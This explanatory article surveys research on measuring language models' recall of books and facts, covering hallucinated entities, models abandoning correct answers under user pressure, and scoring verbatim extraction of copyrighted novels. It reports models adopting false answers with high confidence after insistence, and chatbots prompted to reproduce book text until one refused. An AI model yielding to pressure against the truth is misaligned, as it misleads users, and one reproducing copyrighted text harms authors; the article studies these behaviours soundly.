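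To test this account, the researchers activated the features for a known answer while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then answered that he plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. But the interventions had to be strong compared with the model's normal activity, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

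Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found something similar in other models. The study asked 12 models short questions in Polish about real and invented people and places. In all four model families, the internal state before the answer distinguished real names from invented ones. But only one model, Gemma 4 12B, ever declined to answer on its own, while the others answered even when their internal state marked a name as unfamiliar. By adjusting a single familiarity signal in Gemma, Brzezinka could raise the refusal rate on well-known names from 24 to 100 percent, or lower it on unknown names from 73 percent to zero.

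A model's familiarity with a name is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an earlier study of Polish models, reports that a model's internal signal for a familiar name is separate from whether its answer is right.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) pushed the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal just before it replied. This made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of those replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and did not change correct answers. This direction in the internal state seems to control how a reply begins and to have little to do with what the model knows.

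The same model never declined obscure questions about events before its training data ended, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals concerned later events, and nearly all the questions about those events named a year. A question about a nineteenth-century novel contains no such cue. Kazei tested only models with 3 billion parameters or fewer in the main experiments, and larger models may rely on better signs that they don't know an answer.

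A separate test by Fan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about obscure real ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a real item leaves some trace in the training text, enough to encourage a guess but too little to support a correct answer. The same is probably true of minor characters in famous novels.

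*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 percent of made-up names. How a model responds to a little-known name also depends on its developer's choices. According to *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models usually refuse, while others always produce a confident biography.

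Fame alone doesn't explain these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions about scientists in which a model could choose a wrong candidate, and models hallucinated less when that candidate was the more famous one. A version of Claude at low reasoning effort hallucinated in 17 percent of those cases and 34 percent of the others. The study attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a scientist's link to a prize or an institution. That would fit the Karpathy example, since the paper Claude named belongs to his field, and the mistake about Volney, whose book does appear in the same part of the novel.

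### Giving up a correct answer

A user can also persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens afterwards and whether the correct answer can be recovered.

The experiment began with 1,500 factual questions. Each model was tested only on the questions it answered correctly both in their original wording and in an independent paraphrase. This excludes many lucky guesses and facts that the model can produce only in one form. The requirement is demanding for small models. Llama 3.2 3B met it on 313 questions, and no other model run locally did better.

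The researchers then pressed the model to accept a plausible false answer. Over up to four turns, they contradicted it, asserted the false answer confidently, insisted, and appealed to an authority. As soon as the model explicitly adopted the false answer, they stopped and saved the conversation. Every later test started from its own copy, so no test could affect another. They could also edit a copy, for example by removing the pressure, and compare the results with and without the change for the same failure.

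Llama 3.2 3B eventually accepted a false answer on 300 of its 313 questions. In one case, it correctly said that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, but later accepted Belgrade. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo without committing to it. In a new session, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

The main comparison used 46 such failures from a separate set of questions and kept the final question in each case the same across three conditions. With the full conversation in view, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of the 46 correctly. It answered 42 correctly when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement came before the final question, and 41 in a fresh session. The difference between 16 and 42 is far too large to be due to chance. The model could still produce most of these answers, but something in the full conversation was preventing it.

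This result holds for only one small model, Llama. In the same comparison on Qwen and DeepSeek models, no difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In an earlier run, Qwen 3.5 4B answered 27 of 31 questions correctly with the full conversation and 29 in a fresh session, so there was little lost recall to restore. The figure for Llama also depends on the technical setup. With the full conversation, the model answered 7 of 46 questions correctly in the earlier run and 16 in the corrected one.

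The researchers also tested six larger models through online services, two versions each of Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen. These failed much less often, on 4 to 22 percent of the questions they had earlier passed. Across the 87 failures, they answered 79 correctly when asked again in the same conversation and 75 in a fresh session, so starting again had no general benefit. When the question was reworded and asked after five neutral exchanges, they answered only 57 correctly, so the new wording, the delay or both reduced accuracy more than keeping the false answer in the conversation did.

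The pressure itself was also unusually effective. With 12 other scripts, the three models tested gave way less often by 13 to 29 points on average. Spreading the pressure over several turns, as opposed to putting it all in the last message, raised the rate by 27 points in Qwen 3.5 4B, but the researchers couldn't establish an effect in the other two models. Two of their other findings seem more worrying for anyone who corrects a chatbot as she goes:

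- In 115 cases where a model had given way, a true correction without evidence brought back the right answer 108 times. When the correction was false but came with verified evidence for the truth, the models answered correctly only 24 times. They followed the stated correction far more than the evidence.
- In a closer look at two models, 123 of 124 false answers given under pressure came with a stated confidence of at least 80 percent. Asking how sure the model is would not have revealed the problem.

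### Neutral wording

Users can avoid some of these errors by not asserting what they want to check. Dutta and colleagues tested two versions of 167 conversations in which a model had adopted a false answer. The models repeated the false answer in 70 cases when the conversation asserted the claim and included the model's acceptance of it, and in 13 when the conversation presented the claim as a quotation that nobody had verified.

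Nearly all of this improvement came from Llama 3.2 3B, where the gap was 58 points, compared with 4 for Qwen 3.5 4B. The second version also warned the model that the claim might be false, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of neutral wording. Still, careful wording takes no extra effort. Instead of asking what Felix says when he discovers the theft, the user can ask, "Does Felix ever learn that the creature has the portmanteau? If so, how?" She can add that the novel may not say. If she mentions a detail from an earlier reply, she should describe it as unconfirmed.

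### Asking again in a fresh session

A fresh session removes the false premise, the model's own earlier mistakes and any pressure, but also all the useful context. Dutta and colleagues tested this as an automatic rule. Whenever a model changed its answer, they asked the original question and a paraphrase in two fresh sessions. If the two answers agreed, the system kept that answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

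With Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, the rule eliminated the false answers that had persisted, but there had been only 2 in 200 cases. In a second set of 200 cases, where the user's correction was genuine, the models gave the right answer in 163 without the rule and in none with it, because the fresh sessions discarded the correction along with everything else. The researchers rightly count the rule as a failure.

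For someone studying a model's memory, losing a correction matters less than losing related facts, because an answer that depends on the correction is not recall. The researcher can carry over the related facts she has checked, although none of these studies of false answers tested that.

### Checking claims apart from the draft

A long reply often mixes true and false details, so it makes sense to split it into single claims and check each on its own. An early system, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, looked up each claim but used only short extracts from a search engine. The judge that Fan and colleagues built for their benchmark reads the cited sources themselves. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators about content 88 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the older system.

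Both rely on outside sources. A user who has only the chatbot can ask it about each claim separately in a fresh session, but the answers come from the same weights. Agreement between sessions therefore rules out only an error that arose in the original conversation.

Open questions are safer than lists of options for eliciting recall. When Dutta and colleagues offered four answers and varied their order, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model picked the correct answer in 2 of 18 cases when it came first and in 13 when it came last. A user who does offer options should try them in several orders.

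To check the claim about Volney, she might ask, "Does the creature come across *Ruins of Empires* in *Frankenstein*? If so, how?" If, in the fresh answers, he overhears Felix reading it to Safie, the chatbot's earlier list of books was probably wrong. She can make sure by checking which books are in the portmanteau in chapter 15.

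## Scoring word-for-word recall

A long quotation is harder to score than a list of book titles, where each title is either right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot reproduces a page of *Frankenstein* but leaves out a comma and invents a sentence near the end. Whether that counts as recall depends on how long a match has to be, how many small differences it may contain, and how many attempts the model gets.

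### The 50-token test

The standard test uses a passage of 100 tokens. The researcher gives the model the first 50 as a prefix and lets it write the next 50, which is about 38 English words. The passage counts as recalled only if all 50 tokens match the original. The test usually uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. The model then writes the same continuation every time, so one attempt is enough.

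Shorter matches are too easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model matches a passage without having memorized it. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training text is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that text and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. When the model had to write only 10 tokens, it matched 7.54 percent of the training passages. From the controls, the researchers estimated that 1.84 percent would match without any memory of the passage, about a quarter as many. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. The 0.04 percent came from a single control passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

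The test suits base models, which have been trained to predict the next token but not to act as chatbots. A chatbot tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it, so it can fail the test on text it has memorized.

### Several attempts at the same passage

Greedy decoding can miss wording that a model produces quite often. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 1 13B assigned a probability of 14.3 percent to the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding instead produced a slightly different version with a probability of 14.8 percent, so the standard test marks the passage as a failure. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, would produce the exact words about one time in seven.

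The probability of an exact continuation, p, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90 percent, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. So an exact copy can be rare even when the model gives every token a high probability. Researchers who have the weights can calculate p directly, but a chatbot user has to estimate it by asking several times and counting the exact copies.

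If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. With p = 0.02, 35 attempts give about a 51 percent chance of at least one success, and it takes 149 attempts to reach 95 percent. Each attempt needs a fresh session.

The formula also shows how unequal numbers of attempts can mislead a user. Suppose p is 0.02 with or without staged context. If she tries the staged version 20 times and the bare request once, she has a 33 percent chance of at least one success with the staged version and only a 2 percent chance with the bare request. A fair comparison gives both the same number of attempts and compares how many succeed. Even then, small counts can mislead. If 6 of 20 staged attempts and 1 of 20 bare requests succeed, a gap at least that large would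 still arise by chance about 9 percent of the time if staging made no difference.

Some memorized text is impractical to extract, even with many attempts. In their work on control texts, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, with a later book by the same author that was not. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of the later book's own prose. These passages made up 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the passages that the model would almost certainly produce exactly within 100,000 attempts made up only 12.3 percent.

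The rest may be encoded in the weights, but a user will probably never see it. A passage at the threshold has a p of about 10⁻²¹, so it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore propose calling text "extractable" only if the model will very probably produce it within a stated number of attempts.

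### How recall varies between books and models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports the widest comparison of individual books, covering 200 books and 14 open models. The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers ran the 50-token test on heavily overlapping passages, starting a new one every 10 characters. They counted a continuation as recalled if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. A book's score is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one recalled continuation.

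On randomly chosen passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded only about 0.6 percent of the time. Results varied greatly between books, and the same model had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table shows how much three models could recall of two books when the researchers required a higher probability. All three had trained on Books3, which contains both books. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey.

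| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the 200 books had scores similar to that of *Sandman Slim*. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which recalled the most, the majority scored below 2 percent at the 0.1 percent threshold. Larger models usually recalled more, but size alone doesn't predict the result. Llama 3.1 70B recalled 49.1 percent of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek's 67B model recalled 5.8 and 3.9 percent. The developers probably trained on different text and repeated it a different number of times.

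The score also depends on how much of the book the researcher supplies. Llama 3.1 70B recalled about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50-token prefixes (about three lines) and nearly 80 percent when given 800-token prefixes (about two pages). Better guessing can't explain much of that gain. When the researchers ran the same test on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel the model had never seen, it reproduced only the copyright notice, even with longer prefixes. This is encouraging for staged prompting, although the context here was the book's own text, placed directly before the missing words.

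These tests supply real text before every passage, about half the book in total. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, instead gave Llama 3 70B only the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and let it write 30 more. They then moved the 500-token window forward by 30 tokens to include what the model had just written, and repeated this to the end of the book. After 17 rounds, the window held only the model's own text. The result was still very close to the original.

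Of nine books, only *Alice* could be rebuilt in this way. Llama 3.1 70B was also tested with the real text before each 30-token piece, and each piece was scored by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. *Alice* had a median score of 1, and four other books scored above 0.4. Because the measure ignores word order, a score of 0.4 is far from word-for-word recall.

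The remaining four books scored below 0.2. Two of them appeared in the free library Project Gutenberg after the model's training data ended. The other two were older, but one had two ratings on the book-rating site Goodreads and the other had none. Popularity seems to help, but the number of ratings is a rough guide, since *The First Book of Adam and Eve* scored above 0.4 with only 344 ratings.

The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 70B scored low on all nine books, including *Alice*. Most people use chatbots, so results from a base model probably overstate the recall a user will get from a chatbot built on it.

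### Near copies

Exact matching counts a missing space as a failure, just as it does an invented sentence. In their beam-search study, Cooper and colleagues also counted near copies, defined as continuations within five edits of the original 50 tokens. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The near-match probability of a passage is the total probability of all such continuations.

That sum has too many terms to calculate in full. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the original in no more than two places. Nearly all are nonsense that the model would never write, so the researchers looked only at the likely ones. They used beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and keeps the most probable at each step (here, 20). They then added up the probabilities of the final continuations within five edits of the original.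 This total may omit some near copies, so the true probability is at least as high. For the *Gatsby* passage that greedy decoding missed, the probability was 14 percent for the exact words and at least 72 percent when near copies were included.

The difference was sometimes much larger. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* passed the 0.1 percent threshold only when near copies counted. Of these, 1,289 had an exact-match probability of zero. Some of those had a near-match probability above 0.85, so the model would usually reproduce them with small errors.

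A passage can have a probability of zero because the researchers sampled only from the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step. If the book's next token is not among them, no number of attempts will produce the exact text. The difference can be as small as a space after a dash, as in one passage with a near-match probability of 78 percent. Because the passages overlap, a single such dash can account for several of the 1,289.

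The next table combines both corrections, using OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. It shows the percentage of passages that count as recalled.

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one attempt | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| Probability at least 0.1% | 1.42 | 2.57 |

Allowing both repeated attempts and near copies makes the rate about four times as high as in the standard test. The rates for Wikipedia passages written after training stayed close to zero, so the looser rules counted few lucky guesses as recall.

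Five edits can still change what a passage means. In *Frankenstein*, replacing a few tokens could turn Plutarch into Volney in the list of books the creature finds, and the result would count as a near copy. A user who wants the wording can ignore differences in punctuation, but one who wants a detail has to read the differences. She should also compare the output with the right edition, since a correct copy of the 1818 text will seem to contain mistakes when checked against the 1831 text.

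### Scoring a whole book

Counting edits works for 50 tokens but not for an output of 30,000 words, in which a model may copy a page, invent the next and then return to the text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, designed a measure for this case, which they call near-verbatim recall. It first removes trivial differences, such as capital letters and the style of quotation marks, and then works as follows:

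1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share. Do the same with the text before it and after it until no shared runs remain. This gives a series of matching blocks in the same order in both texts.
2. Merge neighbouring blocks if no more than two words separate them in either text. Then drop every block shorter than 20 words.
3. Merge again, now across gaps of up to ten words, and drop every block shorter than 100 words.
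4. Add up the matching words in the remaining blocks and divide by the number of words in the book.

Both merging steps also require the gap to be about the same length in the two texts.

Suppose a model's version of a paragraph shares runs of 48, 9, 30 and 25 words with the original. One word differs after the 48-word run, one after the 9-word run, and six before the 25-word run. The first merge joins the first three runs into a block of 87 words. The 25-word run stays separate but is long enough to pass the first filter. The second merge bridges the six-word gap to make a block of 112 words, which exceeds the 100-word minimum. The score counts those 112 words and leaves out the eight that differ. If the last run had been 12 words, the first filter would have removed it, and the paragraph would have scored zero because the remaining 87 words fall short of the minimum.

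Near-verbatim recall is deliberately strict. Unlike ROUGE-L, the score used in the RECAP study, it gives no credit for paraphrases. It also excludes correct passages that appear in the wrong order and counts repeated passages only once.

In August and September 2025, the researchers gave chatbots the opening words of 13 books, some better known than others, and told them to continue the text exactly. If the continuation was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued on request for 12 of the 13 books.

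For George Orwell's *1984*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 29,873 words, of which 5,913 were in matching blocks. The book has 100,024 words, so near-verbatim recall is 5,913 / 100,024, or 5.9 percent. The same 5,913 words are 19.8 percent of the output, so about four-fifths of what Gemini wrote was not a long match with Orwell's text. Some of that may have been repetition or correct text in the wrong place, but in the outputs they looked at, the researchers often found new prose that used the book's characters, themes and events.

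The results for five books show that both percentages are worth calculating. The second is not in the paper but can be calculated from its word counts.

| Book | Gemini 2.5 Pro: share of book | Gemini 2.5 Pro: share of output | Grok 3: share of book | Grok 3: share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter (first book) | 74.0% | 80.3% | 69.0% | 78.9% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 9.4% | 80.2% | 14.8% | 63.2% |
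| *1984* | 5.9% | 19.8% | 9.6% | 43.7% |
| *The Hobbit* | 5.2% | 86.0% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| *Frankenstein* | 2.4% | 27.4% | 1.5% | 5.2% |

Gemini and Grok reproduced about the same share of *The Hobbit*. But Gemini stopped after 5,721 words, most of them Tolkien's, while Grok wrote 130,369 words, more than the novel contains, and only 6,910 of them counted as word-for-word recall. Someone reading Grok's version without the book would have had trouble telling which parts were copied.

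The Harry Potter result is unusually high. In 21 of the 24 runs with these two models, near-verbatim recall was 10 percent or less, and in five it was zero. The paper's main text gives slightly higher Harry Potter figures, 76.8 and 70.3 percent, but the word counts in its appendix support the figures in the table.

Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers chose Gemini's settings because they worked best on Harry Potter. Other settings recovered more of *The Great Gatsby*. Most runs followed the book for part of the first chapter, then drifted into the model's own version of the story, so a low score is weak evidence of whether the model could recall chapter ten if given that chapter's opening lines. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or may refuse more often.

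### From a match to the training data

A match of 100 words or more is strong evidence that the model trained on that wording, but much weaker evidence that it trained on the whole book. So Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data. For Gemini and *1984*, those passages total 5,913 words. Gemini may well have trained on the entire novel, but the match doesn't establish this, because Gemini could have seen the passages in websites and other books that quote Orwell.

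*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* describes a clear case of a model learning a book's text from other sources. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it passed the 50-token test at four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote. Matches that include dull passages throughout a book are therefore more likely to come from a full copy, while matches limited to a few famous lines could have come from other sources.

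Some researchers question whether a word-for-word match shows that a model was trained on the passage at all. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training text and trained the models again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the sequences.

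Most of these cases have one of two explanations. Some sequences had near duplicates, which an exact search does not find. Deleting one version of a line from a famous speech, for example, leaves versions with a different comma or an extra word. Other sequences were predictable, like a list that runs "Part I, Part II, Part III". When the researchers also removed text that shared shorter runs of words with the sequences, the rate fell from 40 percent to about 1 percent. In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, a talk on the paper, Liu (2025) still describes a completed sequence as strong evidence that the text was in the training data.

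The same team also trained models further on scrambled versions of texts, for example with random capitals or with some of the words replaced. The models could then produce the originals exactly, even though they had not been trained on them in their normal form. But the researchers made the scrambled versions from the originals, so the text did reach the models in an altered form. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to prove in court that a developer used a particular file, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a model has memorized a page of a novel.

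Cooper and colleagues reply in their work on control texts that a near duplicate is, for practical purposes, a copy of the training text. That seems right, but it doesn't help with predictable text, for which they recommend running the same test on a control text.

One method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen quotation, and treats success as a sign of memorization. It worked on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Llama may have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that, because someone who knows the target text can find a prompt that produces almost anything. The same problem can arise in a staged session if a user with the book open keeps adjusting her hints until the right words appear.

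Even a recent book needs some preparation before it can serve as a control. The researchers paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the same series that repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". They had to remove such quotations because the model had almost certainly seen them. *Frankenstein* has no close match because there can be no new novel by Mary Shelley. A user could take a page of recent fiction in a similar style, but the comparison would be looser, and she should say so when she reports the result.

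### When the model fails to continue

Failing to elicit a text doesn't prove that it was absent from the training data. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on Books3, which contains *Sandman Slim* and *Killer Instinct*, but it recalled less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, and only one passage of *Killer Instinct* scored higher than the control text. Someone without access to the training data couldn't tell these results from those for a book the model had never seen. The same doubt remains about the two obscure older books that Ma and colleagues tested.

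The model may also have memorized the words but not write them. Grok 3 reproduced parts of *1984* until the 24th request to continue, when it refused and offered to carry on the story in its own way. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that further training brought out book text that prompting alone did not.

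## Testing recall of facts and plot against guessing

A chatbot can retell a chapter accurately without copying any of its sentences, and a score based on word-for-word matches would then be close to zero. To score recall of facts and plot, someone has to check the chatbot's statements against the book and estimate how many of them a person could have guessed without reading it.

### Scoring claim by claim

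The scorer first splits the answer into claims small enough to check, and marks each one right, wrong or unverifiable. Suppose a chatbot writes of *Frankenstein*, "One night in the wood, the creature finds a bag of clothes and four books that a traveller has dropped." This makes seven claims: he finds something at night, he finds it in a wood, it is a bag, it holds clothes, it holds books, there are four of them, and a traveller dropped it. The number of books is wrong, because there are three. The claim about the traveller is unverifiable, because Shelley never explains how the bag got there. The other five claims are right.

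Two percentages then describe the answer:

share of stated details that are true = right claims / all claims made

share of wanted details recovered = wanted details given correctly / all wanted details

In the example, 5 of the 7 claims (71 percent) are true. If the scorer wanted the contents of the bag (the clothes and the three titles), the chatbot recovered only one of the four details (25 percent). Researchers usually call these measures precision and recall. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) defines them in much the same way.

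A chatbot can score 100 percent for truth by stating one safe fact. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured how much this matters by having models explain decisions in Formula 1 races. The models had the race data in their prompts, so this didn't test memory, but the same scoring problem applies. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of true claims, 89 percent, though its lead over GPT-5.5 was tiny. It stated only 46 percent of the facts that mattered and ranked last of six models on a score combining the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest share of true claims, 82 percent, but covered 84 percent of the facts and ranked first. In English, Grok covered far more of the facts and ranked first.

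A longer answer can recover more details but can also include more false ones. Jafari and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the researchers' list and covered 44 percent of the list. GPT-4o-mini made about five and covered 43 percent. Evidence from a web search supported 29 percent of Gemini's claims and 39 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. The evidence neither supported nor contradicted most of the remaining claims. A scorer with the full text of the novel should find far fewer claims unverifiable.

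Jafari and colleagues also offer a version in which important facts count for more. That suits a test of how useful an answer is, but in a test of memory it would give more weight to the facts that study guides repeat most often and that a guesser is most likely to get right.

A recall test should count abstentions separately from wrong answers. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives results for 39 short factual questions, averaged over four runs. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 69 percent correctly, got 17 percent wrong and did not attempt 15 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 68 percent correctly, got 32 percent wrong and attempted every question. The two models recalled almost the same number of facts, but when Claude gave an answer it was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for DeepSeek.

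### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Some tests combine right and wrong answers into one score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, without search or other tools. They told each model to answer only if it was confident, and calculated

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

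Abstentions and partly right answers do not change the score. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth, so a net score should be reported with the separate counts.

Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, but Gemini 4 Carbon still reaches 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 46. Fable answered the most questions correctly, 68 percent, and got about 22 percent wrong, judging by its net score. Carbon got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong, judging by its published figures. Fable therefore recovers more facts, but the answers Carbon gives are more often true. The test uses professional questions, so the scores don't show how well either model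 remembers a novel.

### Book summaries written from memory

In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 out-of-copyright novels, and compared the summaries each model wrote from the full text with those it wrote from only the title and author. The models ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, matched each sentence of the summaries to the chapters it described.

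When the models had only the title, about 23 percent of the sentences in their summaries matched no chapter, and the summaries left out 42 percent of the chapters. When the models had the text, those figures were 5 percent and 27 percent. Wikipedia's summaries, written by people, left out 22 percent of the chapters, and 9 percent of their sentences matched none. Some of those sentences gave background, such as the year in which a story is set, so an unmatched sentence isn't necessarily false. But Hicke and colleagues found that the smaller models invented more when they had no text.

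The summaries from memory were also shorter, averaging 477 tokens against 763, which probably explains some of the skipped chapters. A sentence can also match a chapter but get its details wrong. In one Gemini summary of Sheridan Le Fanu's *Carmilla*, written from the title, the vampire's body rests in an inch of blood, but in the novel's version of the scene the blood is seven inches deep. The matching is also imperfect. On four novels that two experts had matched by hand, GPT-OSS 120B scored 80 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken matches.

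Having a model grade the whole summary is simpler but tells the researcher less. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* tested six models, including Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini, which summarised 50 well-known books from memory, with five attempts at each. The same six models then scored the summaries from 1 to 10 against SparkNotes study guides, without knowing which model had written them. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and *Pride and Prejudice* scored highest, at 7.5. The guides may well have been in the training data, so a high score could partly reflect memory of SparkNotes.

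The marks also depended heavily on the judge. Mistral 7B gave an average of 8.8, while Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini each gave an average of 5.4. Llama 3.1 8B marked some summaries down for copying Wikipedia, although a check found no copied text. A single mark combines omissions and errors. Gemini 2.0 described the ending of one *Brave New World* summary as completely fabricated and gave the summary 5 out of 10.

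Automatic similarity measures were no substitute for the judges. A summary that names the wrong murderer may share nearly all its words with a correct summary. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, was close to 0.9 for all six models, and neither it nor ROUGE correlated significantly with the judges' marks.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* compares summaries written from memory with summaries written from the full text. For each of 25 classics, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries of each kind. The same two models then judged all 25 possible pairings of a summary from memory with one from the full text. On average, the summaries from the full text won, whichever model wrote or judged them. Those from memory won some of the comparisons for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. For *The Divine Comedy*,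 the researchers found that some of Gemini's summaries from the full text were incomplete.

The judges in this contest had to say which summary was more complete without seeing the book or a trusted summary, so an invented event could have helped a summary win. The researchers read some of the summaries for the four unusual books and generally agreed with the judges, but they didn't check the other 21 books in the same way.

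Models that grade text are also bad at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a test on clinical notes from which researchers had removed facts. The best set-ups caught only 25 to 37 percent of the omissions. A fixed list of the details to look for makes the task easier, because the grader can check for each one in turn.

### Setting up the controls

The tester first turns off search, other tools, stored memories and custom instructions in the settings. She can also tell the model to rely only on what it already knows. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) includes a well-worded instruction for this. Its advice on uncertainty ends with "if you genuinely do not know, say so rather than guessing". The bare question and the staged version need the same instruction, because it affects how often the model abstains.

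Next she needs a control text, to see how well the model does without recall. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, hid a character's name in passages from 20 well-known books and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4o was right 38.6 percent of the time in English. The models averaged only 1.5 percent on passages from books published in 2024, which they were unlikely to have seen, so the surrounding words are seldom enough to guess the name.

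Results from these new books, like those from the control novels in the RECAP study, probably underestimate how much guessing helps with famous books. A model may know the cast of *Alice in Wonderland* from other sources and guess "Alice" without remembering the passage. Srivastava and colleagues balanced the names to limit this effect, but many of the models' wrong answers were still other characters from the same book.

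A context-only baseline deals with this more directly, because it uses the same book and the same questions. The guessers must not have seen the text, and telling the model under test to forget the book isn't enough. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found a similar problem with economic data. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right for 97.6 percent of quarters before that date, 98.0 percent of later quarters within its training data, and only 40 percent of quarters after its training data ended.

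For a classic, the guessers usually have to be people who haven't read it or seen an adaptation. For a recent book, the guesser can be an older model whose training data ended before publication. The guessers should see everything that was in the model's context before the final question, including its earlier replies, since those may narrow down the answer. If a reply already states the wanted detail, the tester removes that line and credits the model with recalling the detail at that turn. To find out how much her own questions revealed, the tester can show a second group only her side of the conversation.

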